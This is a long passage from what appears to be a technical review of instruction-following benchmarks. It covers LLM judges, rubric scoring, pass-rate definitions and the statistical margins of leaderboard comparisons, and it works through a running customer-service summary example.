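| GPT-5.1 | 72.28 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.08 | One of the four first judges |
| GPT-4o | 55.97 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.65 | One of the four first judges |

GPT-4o, which DIM-Bench and DistractionIF both used as their judge, scored 55.97% on the hard set, barely better than chance. That score doesn't represent its accuracy on criteria in general, because the hard set contains only criteria on which the first four judges disagreed twice, 7% of the original criteria. GPT-4o scored 84.41% on the easy set, which also excludes the criteria those judges agreed on at first.

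Selecting cases where the four initial judges disagree also lowers their scores. At least one of them must be wrong in each case, so the set contains an unusual number of their errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have beaten GPT-4o if GPT-4o had been among the four instead.

The selection probably favours o3, because it helped set the labels. Two people checked 160 labels from the whole benchmark and agreed with 85% of them, with a kappa of 0.70. A judge that always agreed with people would therefore score only about 85%, roughly what o3 scored. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 83.04% is better evidence that a model can handle these cases, because Gemini had no part in the labelling.

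### One criterion at a time, or the whole list

Pan and colleagues also compared judging each criterion in a separate call with judging the whole list at once. On a sample from both sets, they measured the following balanced accuracies, in per cent.

| Judge and method | Verdict only | Reason, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one criterion at a time | 75.5 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4.1, whole list | 63.4 | 70.4 |
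| Qwen2.5-32B, one criterion at a time | 69.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, whole list | 61.0 | 69.9 |

Asking for a reason raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points, and judging criteria separately raised it by 7 to 12. The second gain is probably inflated, because the benchmark contains only criteria on which judges disagreed when they marked whole lists. The easy set's labels also came from the agreement of four judges that marked criteria separately. GPT-4.1 was one of them, so its 95.7% accuracy on that set with the same method is partly circular. On the hard set, where other models set the labels, judging criteria separately raised accuracy by only 4 to 5 points when the judges gave reasons.

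Other studies report similar results but suggest that the effect depends on the judge and the task. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judging criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more likely to mark criteria as met, especially those in the early and middle parts of the list. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found only small and mixed changes in accuracy for long research reports, but still recommends judging criteria in small batches or one at a time when the budget allows.

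*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that separate calls cost 1.82 times as much as whole-list calls with the judge model Luna, and 1.56 times as much with a DeepSeek model. The researchers think the increase is this small mostly because a judge writes something about every criterion either way. Providers also charge less for the parts of a prompt that repeat from call to call. The shop needs a judge for only three criteria per summary, so it has little reason to combine them.

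Qin and colleagues asked GPT-4 the questions one after another in the same conversation, a compromise between asking them separately and all at once. They found this more effective than either alternative, but the judge's earlier verdicts stay in the conversation, so one mistake could lead to another.

### Ranking several answers

A developer who wants to choose the best of several answers, or train a model on the better ones, needs the judge to rank them correctly. *IF-RewardBench*, also presented at ACL in July 2026, tests this with 842 instructions and about seven answers to each, all from the same model. People marked every answer on every criterion, except where a program was available to do it.

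One answer counts as better than another only if it meets every criterion that the other meets and at least one more. Suppose summary A meets all the shop's criteria, B breaks only the word limit, C breaks the word limit and gives the wrong refund, and D's only error is the wrong refund. Then A beats the other three, and B and D both beat C. The benchmark doesn't rank B against D, because the order depends on how much the shop cares about each requirement.

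The judge marks each criterion, and the share of "yes" verdicts determines the ranking. Kendall's correlation measures how closely this ranking matches the correct order, from −1 if every pair is reversed to 1 if every pair is in the right order. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, scored 0.609, while people who had not helped set the labels scored 0.755. Without ties, these scores would mean getting about 80% and 88% of the pairs right. GPT-5.1 scored 0.525 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.395.

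The judges were weakest at recognising failures. *IF-RewardBench* measures this with F1, which combines the share of "failed" verdicts that are correct with the share of unmet criteria that the judge catches. In the worked example, these shares are 57% and 60% respectively, which gives an F1 of 0.59. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.681 on unmet criteria, compared with 0.744 for people. It scored 0.909 on met criteria, but a judge that always said "yes" would score about 0.85, because answers met 74.6% of the criteria.

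Checking separate criteria gave better rankings than asking which of two answers was better overall. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.572 with the first method and 0.513 with the second. Repeating each judgment five times and taking a majority vote raised GLM-4.6's score from 0.422 to 0.484, but further votes brought no improvement. Voting can remove random errors but not mistakes that the judge makes every time, and it made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B.

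Rankings were less accurate when the answers came from stronger models, whose answers to the same instruction may differ less. A judge that the shop has tested only on weak models' summaries may therefore do worse on a newer model's summaries.

### Stating the threshold

Two judges can interpret an answer the same way but differ in how strictly they score it. Pan and colleagues had three judges mark the same answers to CFBench instructions. When the judges checked all the criteria in one call without giving reasons, scores ranged from 55% (GPT-5.1) to 80% (GPT-4o). Judging each criterion separately, with reasons, narrowed that gap to 12 points.

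Clearer criteria can further reduce disagreement between judges. In *SciIF*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 334 university-level science problems with requirements such as defining every symbol or checking the units. The judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, applied different thresholds where the prompt gave none, such as whether to ignore an error of 0.1 or only one of 0.01. After the researchers clarified the prompt, the judges' scores changed from 68.7% and 88.0% to 79.1% and 81.4%, narrowing the gap from 19.3 points to 2.3.

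To find the unclear thresholds, the researchers compared the judges' verdicts on sample answers. In one set of 50 answers, the judges disagreed about at least one requirement in 19. One dispute concerned a biology answer that used the symbols S₁ and S₂ but defined only a general symbol for the substance. The revised prompt requires the answer to give the meaning and unit of each symbol at least once, though not necessarily in a table. A general definition covers S₁ and S₂ only if the answer explains how they relate to the general symbol.

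The shop's criterion about damage, "Says that the item arrived broken or damaged", needs the same treatment because it doesn't specify whether "faulty kettle" is enough. The shop could add that "faulty" and "not working" count, but "a problem with a kettle" doesn't. It could then test whether the judge applies this rule by changing an answer so that the correct verdict flips, as ComplexConstraints does.

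Two judges can have similar overall scores but disagree on many individual answers, and even if they agree, both can be wrong. Judges with pass rates of 79.1% and 81.4% could disagree on as many as 39.5% of the verdicts if they rejected entirely different answers.

*SciIF* passes a requirement only if both judges accept it. If two judges had the error rates in the worked example and made their mistakes independently, together they would catch 84% of the unmet criteria instead of 60%, but they would also reject nearly 10% of the met ones instead of 5%. The reported pass rate would fall to 82.8%, although the true rate is 90%.

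### Comparing the judge with experts

Even experts disagree about some criteria, so a benchmark builder needs to know how much disagreement is normal. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) measured this before choosing a judge for *MA-Bench*, released in October 2026. In this benchmark, a model reads ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and writes a planning brief. There are ten crises, with 1,257 criteria in total.

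Four trained military planners gave verdicts on the same 190 criteria. The average kappa between two planners was 0.43, with pairs ranging from 0.30 to 0.60. The researchers accepted a judge only if its kappa with the planners' majority was at least 0.43 and its F1 on failed criteria was at least 0.80. GPT-5.6 qualified, with a kappa of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.82. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa was 0.43 and Claude Opus 5's was 0.34, and neither reached the required F1.

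The judge's kappa of 0.54 with the planners' majority isn't comparable to the planners' 0.43 with one another, because a majority is less erratic than one person and therefore easier to agree with. The comparison with the majority also leaves out the 26 of 190 criteria on which the planners split two against two. The average kappa between the judge and individual planners was 0.40, slightly below the planners' 0.43. Each planner's agreement with the majority of the other three averaged 0.52, and the judge's agreement with the same majorities was 0.46. GPT-5.6 therefore did slightly worse than a typical planner, though it was within their range.

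Matching the experts is also a low standard when they agree so little. Part of the disagreement here came from confusing wording. Some criteria describe a mistake, such as treating a suspicion as fact, and "pass" means the brief made the mistake. On the most serious of these, the planners' majority gave a "fail" 91% of the time and the judge only 55%. Their kappa was 0.21. The researchers later corrected thirteen such criteria that they had worded the other way round. A builder can avoid the confusion by writing "doesn't treat the suspicion as fact", so that "pass" always means something good.

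The judge never saw the documents, because each criterion contained the correct answer and the conditions for passing and failing. It marked all the criteria for a brief, up to 170, in one call and listed only the failures. This saves money, but any failure the judge overlooks counts as a pass. Its near-expert agreement suggests that a strong model can handle a long list if the criteria are this explicit.

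The choice of judge affected the scores more than the ranking. On a shared set of briefs, Claude Opus 5 gave GPT-6 Astra 0.638 and GPT-5.6 gave it 0.530, but the two judges ranked ten models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.94. None of the three judges favoured models from its own company by more than 0.03. The order of models whose scores are far apart is therefore more reliable than the exact scores.

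### Validating a judge

The shop could test a judge for its three criteria as follows:

1. Collect summaries from strong and weak models, and edit some to add errors, until each criterion has about 150 summaries that meet it and 150 that don't.
2. Have two people label each summary without seeing the judge's verdicts, and have a third settle disagreements. Record how often the first two agreed.
3. Use 50 summaries of each kind to compare judges from several companies, clarify the criteria and choose a judge and a prompt.
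4. Measure the chosen judge on the other 200, separately for each criterion.
5. Keep the judge's exact version, settings and prompt fixed, and repeat step 4 if any of them changes.

The sample needs extra failures because ordinary answers contain too few. If summaries meet a criterion 90% of the time, a random sample of 200 has only about 20 failures. If the judge rejected 60% of them, the margin of error on that rate would be about 21 percentage points, compared with about 10 if there were 100 failures. Some of the failures should come from models, because failures a person creates by editing an answer may be easier to spot.

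The shop should not assume that ordinary summaries have the same mix of met and unmet criteria as this sample. In a sample with equal numbers of each, 92% of the example judge's "failed" verdicts would be correct, compared with 57% when answers meet 90% of the criteria. The shop should measure the judge's acceptance and rejection rates separately, then use them to calculate how often its verdicts would be correct on ordinary summaries.

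These rates can also correct the pass rate. Rearranging the formula from Lee and colleagues gives

estimated true rate = (reported rate + *r* − 1) / (*a* + *r* − 1).

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.895 − 0.4) / 0.55 = 0.90. But dividing by 0.55 nearly doubles the uncertainty in the reported rate, and *a* and *r* are uncertain too. Even if the judge checked an unlimited number of answers and 200 human labels were split in the best way between met and unmet criteria, the corrected rate would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Without a judge, human labels on 200 randomly chosen criteria would give a margin of about 4 points. A judge this weak helps the shop only if it can reuse the same measurements of *a* and *r* for many models.

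Reusing the judge's error rates for another model is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected scores and comparisons between models can become much less reliable as the judge gets worse. Suppose model A meets 90% of the criteria and the judge catches 60% of its failures. Model B meets only 88%, but its mistakes are subtler and the judge catches 40% of them. The reported rates are 89.5% for A and 90.8% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 90% and 92.4%, which widens the worse model's lead. The shop should label some summaries from each model it wants to compare.

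A second judge can show where human labels are most useful. In 506 human-labelled cases, Pan and colleagues found that their four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, but the majority was right only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. It is therefore better to have a person settle disagreements than to go with the majority. With two independent judges like the one in the example, a person would check about 134 of 1,000 verdicts, and errors would fall from 85 to about 18. The benefit would be smaller if the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

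Using the same version of the judge throughout matters even if a newer one is better. Qin and colleagues scored six models with one version of GPT-4 and then with a newer one. The models' ranking stayed the same, but every score fell by 4 to 6 points. A team that changed judges between two tests could easily mistake a drop like this for a decline in its model.

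## Turning verdicts into a score

Marking one model on the shop's 300 planned tasks produces more than a thousand verdicts, which is too many to read through when choosing a model. The shop needs to combine them into one number or a few. The two usual ways of doing this can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Two pass rates

The criterion pass rate is the share of all criteria that a model's answers meet. The task pass rate is the share of tasks on which the answer meets every criterion. Suppose two models each summarise ten transcripts, and each summary has eight criteria. Model A fails one criterion in each of six summaries. Model B writes eight perfect summaries but misreads the other two transcripts and fails five criteria on each. Model A has the higher criterion pass rate (92.5% to 87.5%), but Model B has the higher task pass rate (80% to 40%).

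| | Criteria met | Criterion pass rate | Perfect summaries | Task pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 74 of 80 | 92.5% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Model B | 70 of 80 | 87.5% | 8 of 10 | 80% |

If the summaries go straight to customers, the shop should use the task pass rate and choose Model B, because six of Model A's ten summaries contain a mistake. The criterion pass rate is more useful to a developer. A model that goes from meeting three criteria per summary to meeting seven has made a lot of progress, but its task pass rate is still zero.

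Task pass rates also depend on how many criteria each task has. A model that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 66% of tasks with eight criteria and 34% of tasks with 21. A score of 40% on a benchmark with long rubrics may therefore reflect better work than 60% on one with short rubrics.

The criterion pass rate is also ambiguous, because it can be calculated over all criteria or averaged across tasks. Suppose one answer meets both criteria of a short task and another meets 10 of the 20 criteria of a long one. Pooling the criteria gives 12/22 = 55%, but averaging the two tasks' rates gives 75%. Mehta and colleagues averaged by task when they reported the rise from 57.9% to 73.4% in training.

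A builder can also set a threshold between the two. In the tax tasks of *DAYJOB*, Surge AI's family of tests of professional work, an attempt passes if it scores at least 95% on the rubric. With 20 equally weighted criteria, an answer can miss one and still pass. With the shop's eight criteria, an answer would still have to meet all of them, since seven out of eight is only 87.5%.

### Levels and dependencies

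Neither pass rate reflects how requirements build on one another. FollowBench, from 2023, adds constraints to the same request one level at a time. In the shop example, level 1 might be "summarise in three numbered points", level 2 would add the word limit, level 3 the order number, and so on up to level 5. One of its scores is the number of consecutive levels a model passes, starting from level 1. A model that passes levels 1, 2 and 4 but fails level 3 scores 2.

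Because the request stays the same, a change in topic can't explain a drop between levels. But the order of the constraints affects the score. If the builder adds the hardest one at level 2, most models will score 1, however well they handle the others.

ComplexBench (Wen et al., 2024) focuses on how constraints combine. In an And structure, the answer must meet several constraints at once. In a Chain, the model must complete steps in order, and later steps build on earlier ones. In a Selection, a condition determines which instruction applies. The scoring follows these structures, so a criterion fails automatically if one it depends on has failed.

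Suppose the kettle cost £40 and the shop extends its request: "Find the final refund decision and work out the amount in pounds. If it is less than the full price, add the complaints team's phone number." One model's summary reports a full refund of £40 but includes the phone number anyway.

| Criterion | Depends on | Judged alone | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has three numbered points | Nothing | Pass | Pass |
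| Has fewer than 80 words | Nothing | Pass | Pass |
| Gives the refund as 50% | Nothing | Fail | Fail |
| Gives the amount in pounds that matches its stated percentage | Refund | Pass | Fail |
| Adds the phone number | Refund | Pass | Fail |

The summary scores 4 out of 5 without the rule and 2 out of 5 with it. Taking away the point for the phone number seems right, because the model had no reason to add the number if it had treated the refund as full. Losing the arithmetic point is harsher, because £40 is 100% of the price, and many school examiners would give a mark for a correct calculation from a wrong figure.

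The shop would pay out the wrong amount either way, so it may prefer the strict rule. A developer looking for the cause of the error may not want that rule, because it counts one misreading as three failures. The choice doesn't affect the task pass rate, because the strict rule only takes marks away from answers that have already failed something.

### Weights and negative points

HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark with 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, assigns points to each criterion. Criteria that describe something harmful have negative points. An answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of all the positive points.

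The shop could weight its eight criteria in the same way.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the refund as 50% | 8 |
| Gives the order number | 3 |
| Is in English | 2 |
| Says that the item arrived broken | 2 |
| Has three numbered points | 1 |
| Has fewer than 80 words | 1 |
| Names the customer | −4 |
| Makes another unsupported claim | −4 |

The positive points add up to 17. With equal weights, a summary whose only fault was the wrong refund scored 7 out of 8, while one that had the right refund but named Dana Reed and ran to 120 words in a single paragraph scored 5. With these points, the first summary scores 9/17 = 53% and the second scores (15 − 4)/17 = 65%.

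The order reverses because the refund is worth 8 points. At 6 points the two summaries would tie, and at 5 the one with the wrong refund would win. The shop should therefore fix the points before it sees any model's answers, and publish the unweighted results too. The choice of what a benchmark covers also weights the score, though less visibly.

Negative points also prevent an answer from earning credit just for avoiding something prohibited. An empty answer scores 38% on the shop's unweighted rubric because it meets three of the eight criteria by being short, not naming the customer and making no unsupported claims. Under the points system, it earns only the point for length, or 6%.

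Mehta and colleagues propose a similar formula for training. The reward is the share of required criteria met, plus *α* times the share of bonus criteria met, minus *β* times the share of penalty criteria broken, so avoiding a penalty adds nothing to the reward. Their instruction-following experiment treated every criterion as required and set *α* and *β* to zero, so it didn't test whether bonuses and penalties help.

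### ComplexIF

How quickly the task pass rate falls as requirements pile up is a question that Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, investigated with 14 models. Their benchmark, released in November 2026, consists of conversations in which the user adds constraints along the way and the final answer has to meet all of them. An automatic pipeline builds the tasks:

1. A language model takes requests from existing benchmarks, including InFoBench, and removes every requirement about the form of the answer, which leaves only topics.
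2. The pipeline draws one to three constraints for each topic from 54 of the 58 types in IFBench and fills in the details, such as keywords and numbers.
3. A model playing the user plans a conversation of four to ten turns. It asks only for content, so that its requests can't contradict the constraints.
4. A model writes each constraint into one of the user's turns. If the rewriting changes or drops a number or a quoted phrase, a program discards the task.
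5. A strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, plays the assistant, and the simulated user adapts to its replies.
6. The strong model writes up to eight final answers. The researchers keep the task only if at least one of them meets every constraint.

This filter does the opposite of the one in AdvancedIF, which kept requests that a model had failed and so raised the share of impossible ones. Every task here had a known solution when the researchers built it, though a later update to the checking programs made three reference answers fail. But "solvable" is a weak guarantee, since a task that the strong model solves only 5% of the time still has a 34% chance of passing the filter (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34).

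After the filter, the researchers balanced the types of constraint and the lengths of the conversations, producing a program-checked split with 1,245 tasks and 2,132 constraints. A second split, the rubric split, has 1,471 tasks and 10,003 criteria and covers matters such as tone and audience. For this split, Claude Opus 4.6 adapted AdvancedIF's prompts to new topics, wrote new criteria, and had to solve each task in at most eight tries. Programs check about a fifth of these criteria, and three judge models check the rest.

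The table gives pass rates, in per cent, for five models and the average of all 14.

| Model | Program-checked tasks | Program-checked criteria | Rubric tasks | Rubric criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4 | 61.6 | 72.9 | 92.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8 | 42.7 | 64.0 | 91.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6 | 38.4 | 69.7 | 93.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.9 | 23.7 | 55.4 | 86.6 |
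| Average of 14 | 25.1 | 37.5 | 64.5 | 90.6 |

The two pass rates also rank models differently on the rubric split, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 met slightly more criteria than Gemini 3.1 Pro but passed fewer tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 may have had an advantage on the rubric split, where it came first. It wrote the tasks, the filter removed any that it failed eight times, and it was one of the judges. The filter might explain its lead, but the researchers don't test for that. Its own judging doesn't explain the lead, because it also came first with each of the other two judges.

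The constraints checked by a program can be very strict. In one task, the last word of each sentence in a poem had to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so it failed.

### Why the pass rate falls more slowly than expected

On the program-checked split, the average task pass rate was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. If models had an independent 33.4% chance of meeting each constraint, the rates would be 0.334² = 11.2% with two and 0.334³ = 3.7% with three. Xu and colleagues also published results for individual models, which can be used to work out roughly where the difference comes from.

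| Calculation | Two constraints | Three constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the average single-constraint rate | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| Multiply each model's single-constraint rate, then average | 12.3% | 5.0% |
| Multiply each model's rate for constraints in tasks of that size, then average | 17.2% | 6.2% |
| Actual task pass rate | 20.5% | 12.5% |

Averaging after multiplying makes a small difference because the strongest model does far better than the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.3% of the single-constraint tasks, and the square of that is about 35%.

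The mix of constraints matters more, at least with two constraints. Models met 33.4% of constraints that appeared alone, 40.1% of those in two-constraint tasks and 37.6% of those in three-constraint tasks. The filter probably removed hard constraints more often when they came in combinations, since adding constraints is unlikely to have made each one easier. Suppose the strong model meets a hard constraint 20% of the time. It would solve a task with that constraint alone at least once in eight tries 83% of the time. With two such constraints, its chance of solving the task on each try is 4%, so the task would pass the filter only 28% of the time. The later sampling, which evened out the types, may also have changed the mix.

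The remaining gap, 3.3 points with two constraints and 6.3 with three, suggests that successes cluster in the same tasks. Suppose a model meets each constraint 60% of the time in one half of the tasks and 20% in the other half, so it meets 40% of the constraints overall. If meeting one constraint were independent of meeting another across all tasks, the model would pass 16% of the two-constraint tasks. Instead it passes 36% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. With three constraints, it would pass 6.4% under independence but passes 11.2%. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on a slightly smaller set of tasks and found gaps of 3.0 and 6.0 points, which they also attributed to tasks in which every constraint is hard to meet.

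FollowBench's design would separate these influences better, because adding constraints to the same conversation would hold the topic and the earlier constraints fixed. ComplexIF instead compares different tasks with one, two and three constraints.

The paper attributes the benchmark's difficulty mainly to satisfying several constraints at once. This explanation fits the rubric split better than the program-checked split. In the rubric split, the share of criteria met stayed between 84% and 93% regardless of how many a task had, while the task pass rate fell from 75.7% with one to three criteria to 28.3% with 15 to 20. The explanation is only partly right for the program-checked split, where the average model failed two-thirds of the tasks with only one constraint.

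### Reasoning and the choice of judge

Models passed many more tasks when they reasoned before answering. On the program-checked split, Qwen3.5 27B passed 37.6% of the tasks with reasoning and 22.3% without it, and the smaller Qwen3.5 9B passed 28.0% and 16.0%. GPT-OSS 120B scored 12.7% at low reasoning effort, 16.5% at medium and 23.1% at high. Reasoning also produced several times as much text, increasing the Qwen models' output from about 700 tokens per answer to more than 5,000.

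These gains also cast doubt on the main ranking, because Xu and colleagues ran the commercial models with reasoning on and nearly all the open-weight models with it off. Qwen3.5 27B scored 22.2% in the main results and ranked ninth of the 14 models. With reasoning on, it scored 37.6%, which would have placed it second, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

Three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, marked the same answers on the rubric split. Changing the judge moved a model's task pass rate by 7.1 points on average. Claude gave 12 of the 14 models their highest score, and GPT-5.5 gave 13 of the 14 their lowest. All three judges still ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97.

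The judges agreed only moderately on single criteria, with a kappa between 0.53 and 0.64, and the task pass rate magnifies such disagreements. Claude and GPT-5.5 gave different verdicts on 4.4% of all criteria, so their overall criterion pass rates can differ by at most 4.4 points, but their average task pass rates differed by 6.9 points.

### Ten turns and fifty turns

Conversation length had no detectable effect on the pass rate in ComplexIF. The rate rose by 0.53 points per extra turn, with a standard error of 0.46, so the change from four to ten turns could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 9. Models also met constraints from the opening turn as often as those from recent turns.

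*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found a different result in much longer conversations. It simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, using constraints that a model had extracted from real chats. It counted each turn as a success only if the answer met all the constraints then in force. The table gives the average fall in the success rate for 11 models.

| Constraints | Fall from turn 1 to turn 50 |
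|---|---|
| One, from the start | 26% |
| Three, from the start | 38% |
| One at the start, two more later | 63% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% |

The 63% figure exaggerates the effect of length, because the model has one constraint to meet at turn 1 and three at turn 50. But once all three constraints were in place, models that had received them gradually did worse than models that had them from the start, so adding constraints gradually seems to hurt performance in itself.

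In another set of conversations, a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Each time, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level and then fell again. This suggests that models can follow a new instruction late in a conversation but have more trouble continuing to follow an old one.

These drops occur within five or ten turns, so differences in conversation length alone don't easily explain why the two benchmarks disagree. A more likely explanation is that ComplexIF gives each model a fixed conversation in which a strong model wrote the earlier replies. In the paper's example, those replies already follow the constraints, so the tested model has a pattern to copy. In SEQUOR, a model continues from its own replies, including its mistakes. ComplexIF's filter may also have removed some conversations that were hard because they were long.

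SEQUOR's absolute scores are uncertain because its judge, GPT-OSS 120B, wrongly rejected 11.5% of the answers that other models had written to meet a constraint. If such errors were independent, a model that perfectly followed three constraints would score about 69%. The declines in score during a conversation are more reliable than the scores themselves, because the same judge marked every turn. But when a conversation grew too long for a model to process, the researchers kept only a sliding window of it, so some models may no longer have seen the opening constraint.

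Another way to score a long conversation is to measure how long it lasts. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ends each conversation when the simulated user runs out of patience, and finds that the differences between models become clearer as the conversations go on.

### The margin around 40.4%

Mehta and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro led the ComplexConstraints leaderboard on 3 June 2026 with a task pass rate of 40.4%. GPT-5.5 came second with 38.7%, and the next five models ranged from 36.9% for Gemini 3.5 Flash down to 33.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, in seventh place. The public benchmark has only 75 prompts, so another 75 of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores.

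A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers drew many sets of 75 prompts and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true pass rate. For the leading score, the margin either way is

1.96 × √(0.404 × 0.596 / 75) = 11.1 percentage points,

so the interval runs from about 29% to 52%. All seven scores lie inside it.

The real margin is probably a little smaller, because the leaderboard must average several answers per prompt. Another model scored 0.4%, which is impossible with one answer to each of the 75 prompts, since a single pass would give 1.3%.

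Comparing two models requires the margin on the difference between their scores, which for separate samples is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. The first and seventh models differ by 6.8 points, with a margin of up to 15.4, so these figures can't establish which of the seven is best. Separating the first and seventh would take about 385 prompts if each model answered a different set. Kimi K2.5 scores 18.7%, clearly behind the leader, because the difference of 21.7 points exceeds the margin of 14.2 on that difference.

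The common check of whether two intervals overlap can miss a real difference between models. Scale Labs reports margins with its scores for MultiChallenge, the test of long conversations. GPT 6.1 Sol scores 81.95 ± 4.16 and Muse Spark scores 75.52 ± 4.05, so their intervals overlap. But if these are 95% margins, the difference of 6.43 points is larger than its own margin of √(4.16² + 4.05²) = 5.81, so GPT 6.1 Sol is probably better. Gemini 4 Argon scores 78.70 ± 5.30, which is too close to both scores to rank it against either model.

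The formula breaks down for scores at or near 0% or 100%. It gives a margin of zero for the two models on the June leaderboard that scored 0%. As a rule of thumb, a model that fails all *n* prompts could still have a true pass rate of up to about 3/*n*, which is 4% for 75 prompts.

The margin of error for a criterion pass rate needs a different calculation, because criteria for the same prompt aren't independent. Treating all 1,559 criteria as independent would give a margin of only 2 points at a pass rate of 80%. The usual method is the bootstrap. A program draws 75 prompts at random from the original 75, allowing repeats, and calculates the score from all their criteria. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

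The top score on ComplexConstraints has risen 33 points since June, which chance can't explain if the score is still the task pass rate. Later in 2026, Surge AI listed Gemini 4 Hydrogen first with 73.7% and GPT 6.1 Sol sixth with 70.1%. The order of the top six is no clearer than before, because only 3.6 points separate them and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. GPT 6 Astra led an earlier Surge AI listing with 70.8%. It is now fourth with the same score because three more Gemini models have joined the list above it.

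### Comparing models on the same prompts

A paired comparison can reduce the margin at no extra cost. Both models answer the same prompts, so a prompt that both pass or both fail says nothing about which is better. Let *b* be the number of prompts that only model A passes, *c* the number that only model B passes, and *n* the total. The difference between their pass rates is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its margin is approximately

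1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

Suppose model A passes 30 of 75 prompts and model B passes 25, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference depends on how often both models pass the same prompts.

| | Only A passes | Only B passes | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 prompts, unrelated successes | 20 | 15 | 15.4 points |
| 75 prompts, mostly the same successes | 6 | 1 | 6.7 points |
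| 300 prompts, same proportions | 24 | 4 | 3.4 points |

Pairing more than halves the margin of error when the models succeed on mostly the same prompts, but 75 prompts are still too few to tell which model is better. The formula is rough with only seven disagreements, so an exact calculation is safer. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and seven tosses would split 6 to 1 or more unevenly 12.5% of the time. The same pattern across the shop's 300 tasks would be convincing.

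The leaderboard's totals aren't enough for this calculation because they don't show which prompts each model passed, so builders should publish the result for every prompt. Choosing the comparison in advance also helps. The June leaderboard has 18 models and therefore 153 pairs. Even if all 18 were equally good, a reader who tested every pair would find seven or eight "clear" differences on average.

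### Running the test more than once

Models usually vary their answers from run to run, so a model may pass a prompt in one run and fail it in the next. Averaging repeated runs removes some of this variation, but how much that helps depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

Suppose a model always passes 20% of the prompts, never passes 40%, and passes the remaining 40% half the time. Its true pass rate is 40%. On 75 prompts, the margin of error is 11.1 points with one run and 9.4 with three, and more runs can't bring it below about 8.5. The remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of prompts, so reducing it requires more prompts.

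If the builder runs each prompt several times, they also have to decide which pass rate to report. A model with a 70% chance of passing a prompt on each run will pass at least one of three independent runs 97% of the time and all three 34% of the time. The average pass rate suits a shop that generates each summary once and uses it. The rate of passing at least once suits a shop that can check the answers reliably and try again. ComplexIF also used this rate to select its tasks.

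The share of tasks a model passes on every run is a suitable score for work that has to be dependable. Mehta and colleagues report both this share and the average pass rate for GLM 4.6, a model trained to carry out office tasks with software tools. On Toolathlon, a separate benchmark of long tasks, its average pass rate rose from 18.8% to 25.6% after training, and the share of tasks it solved on all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%.
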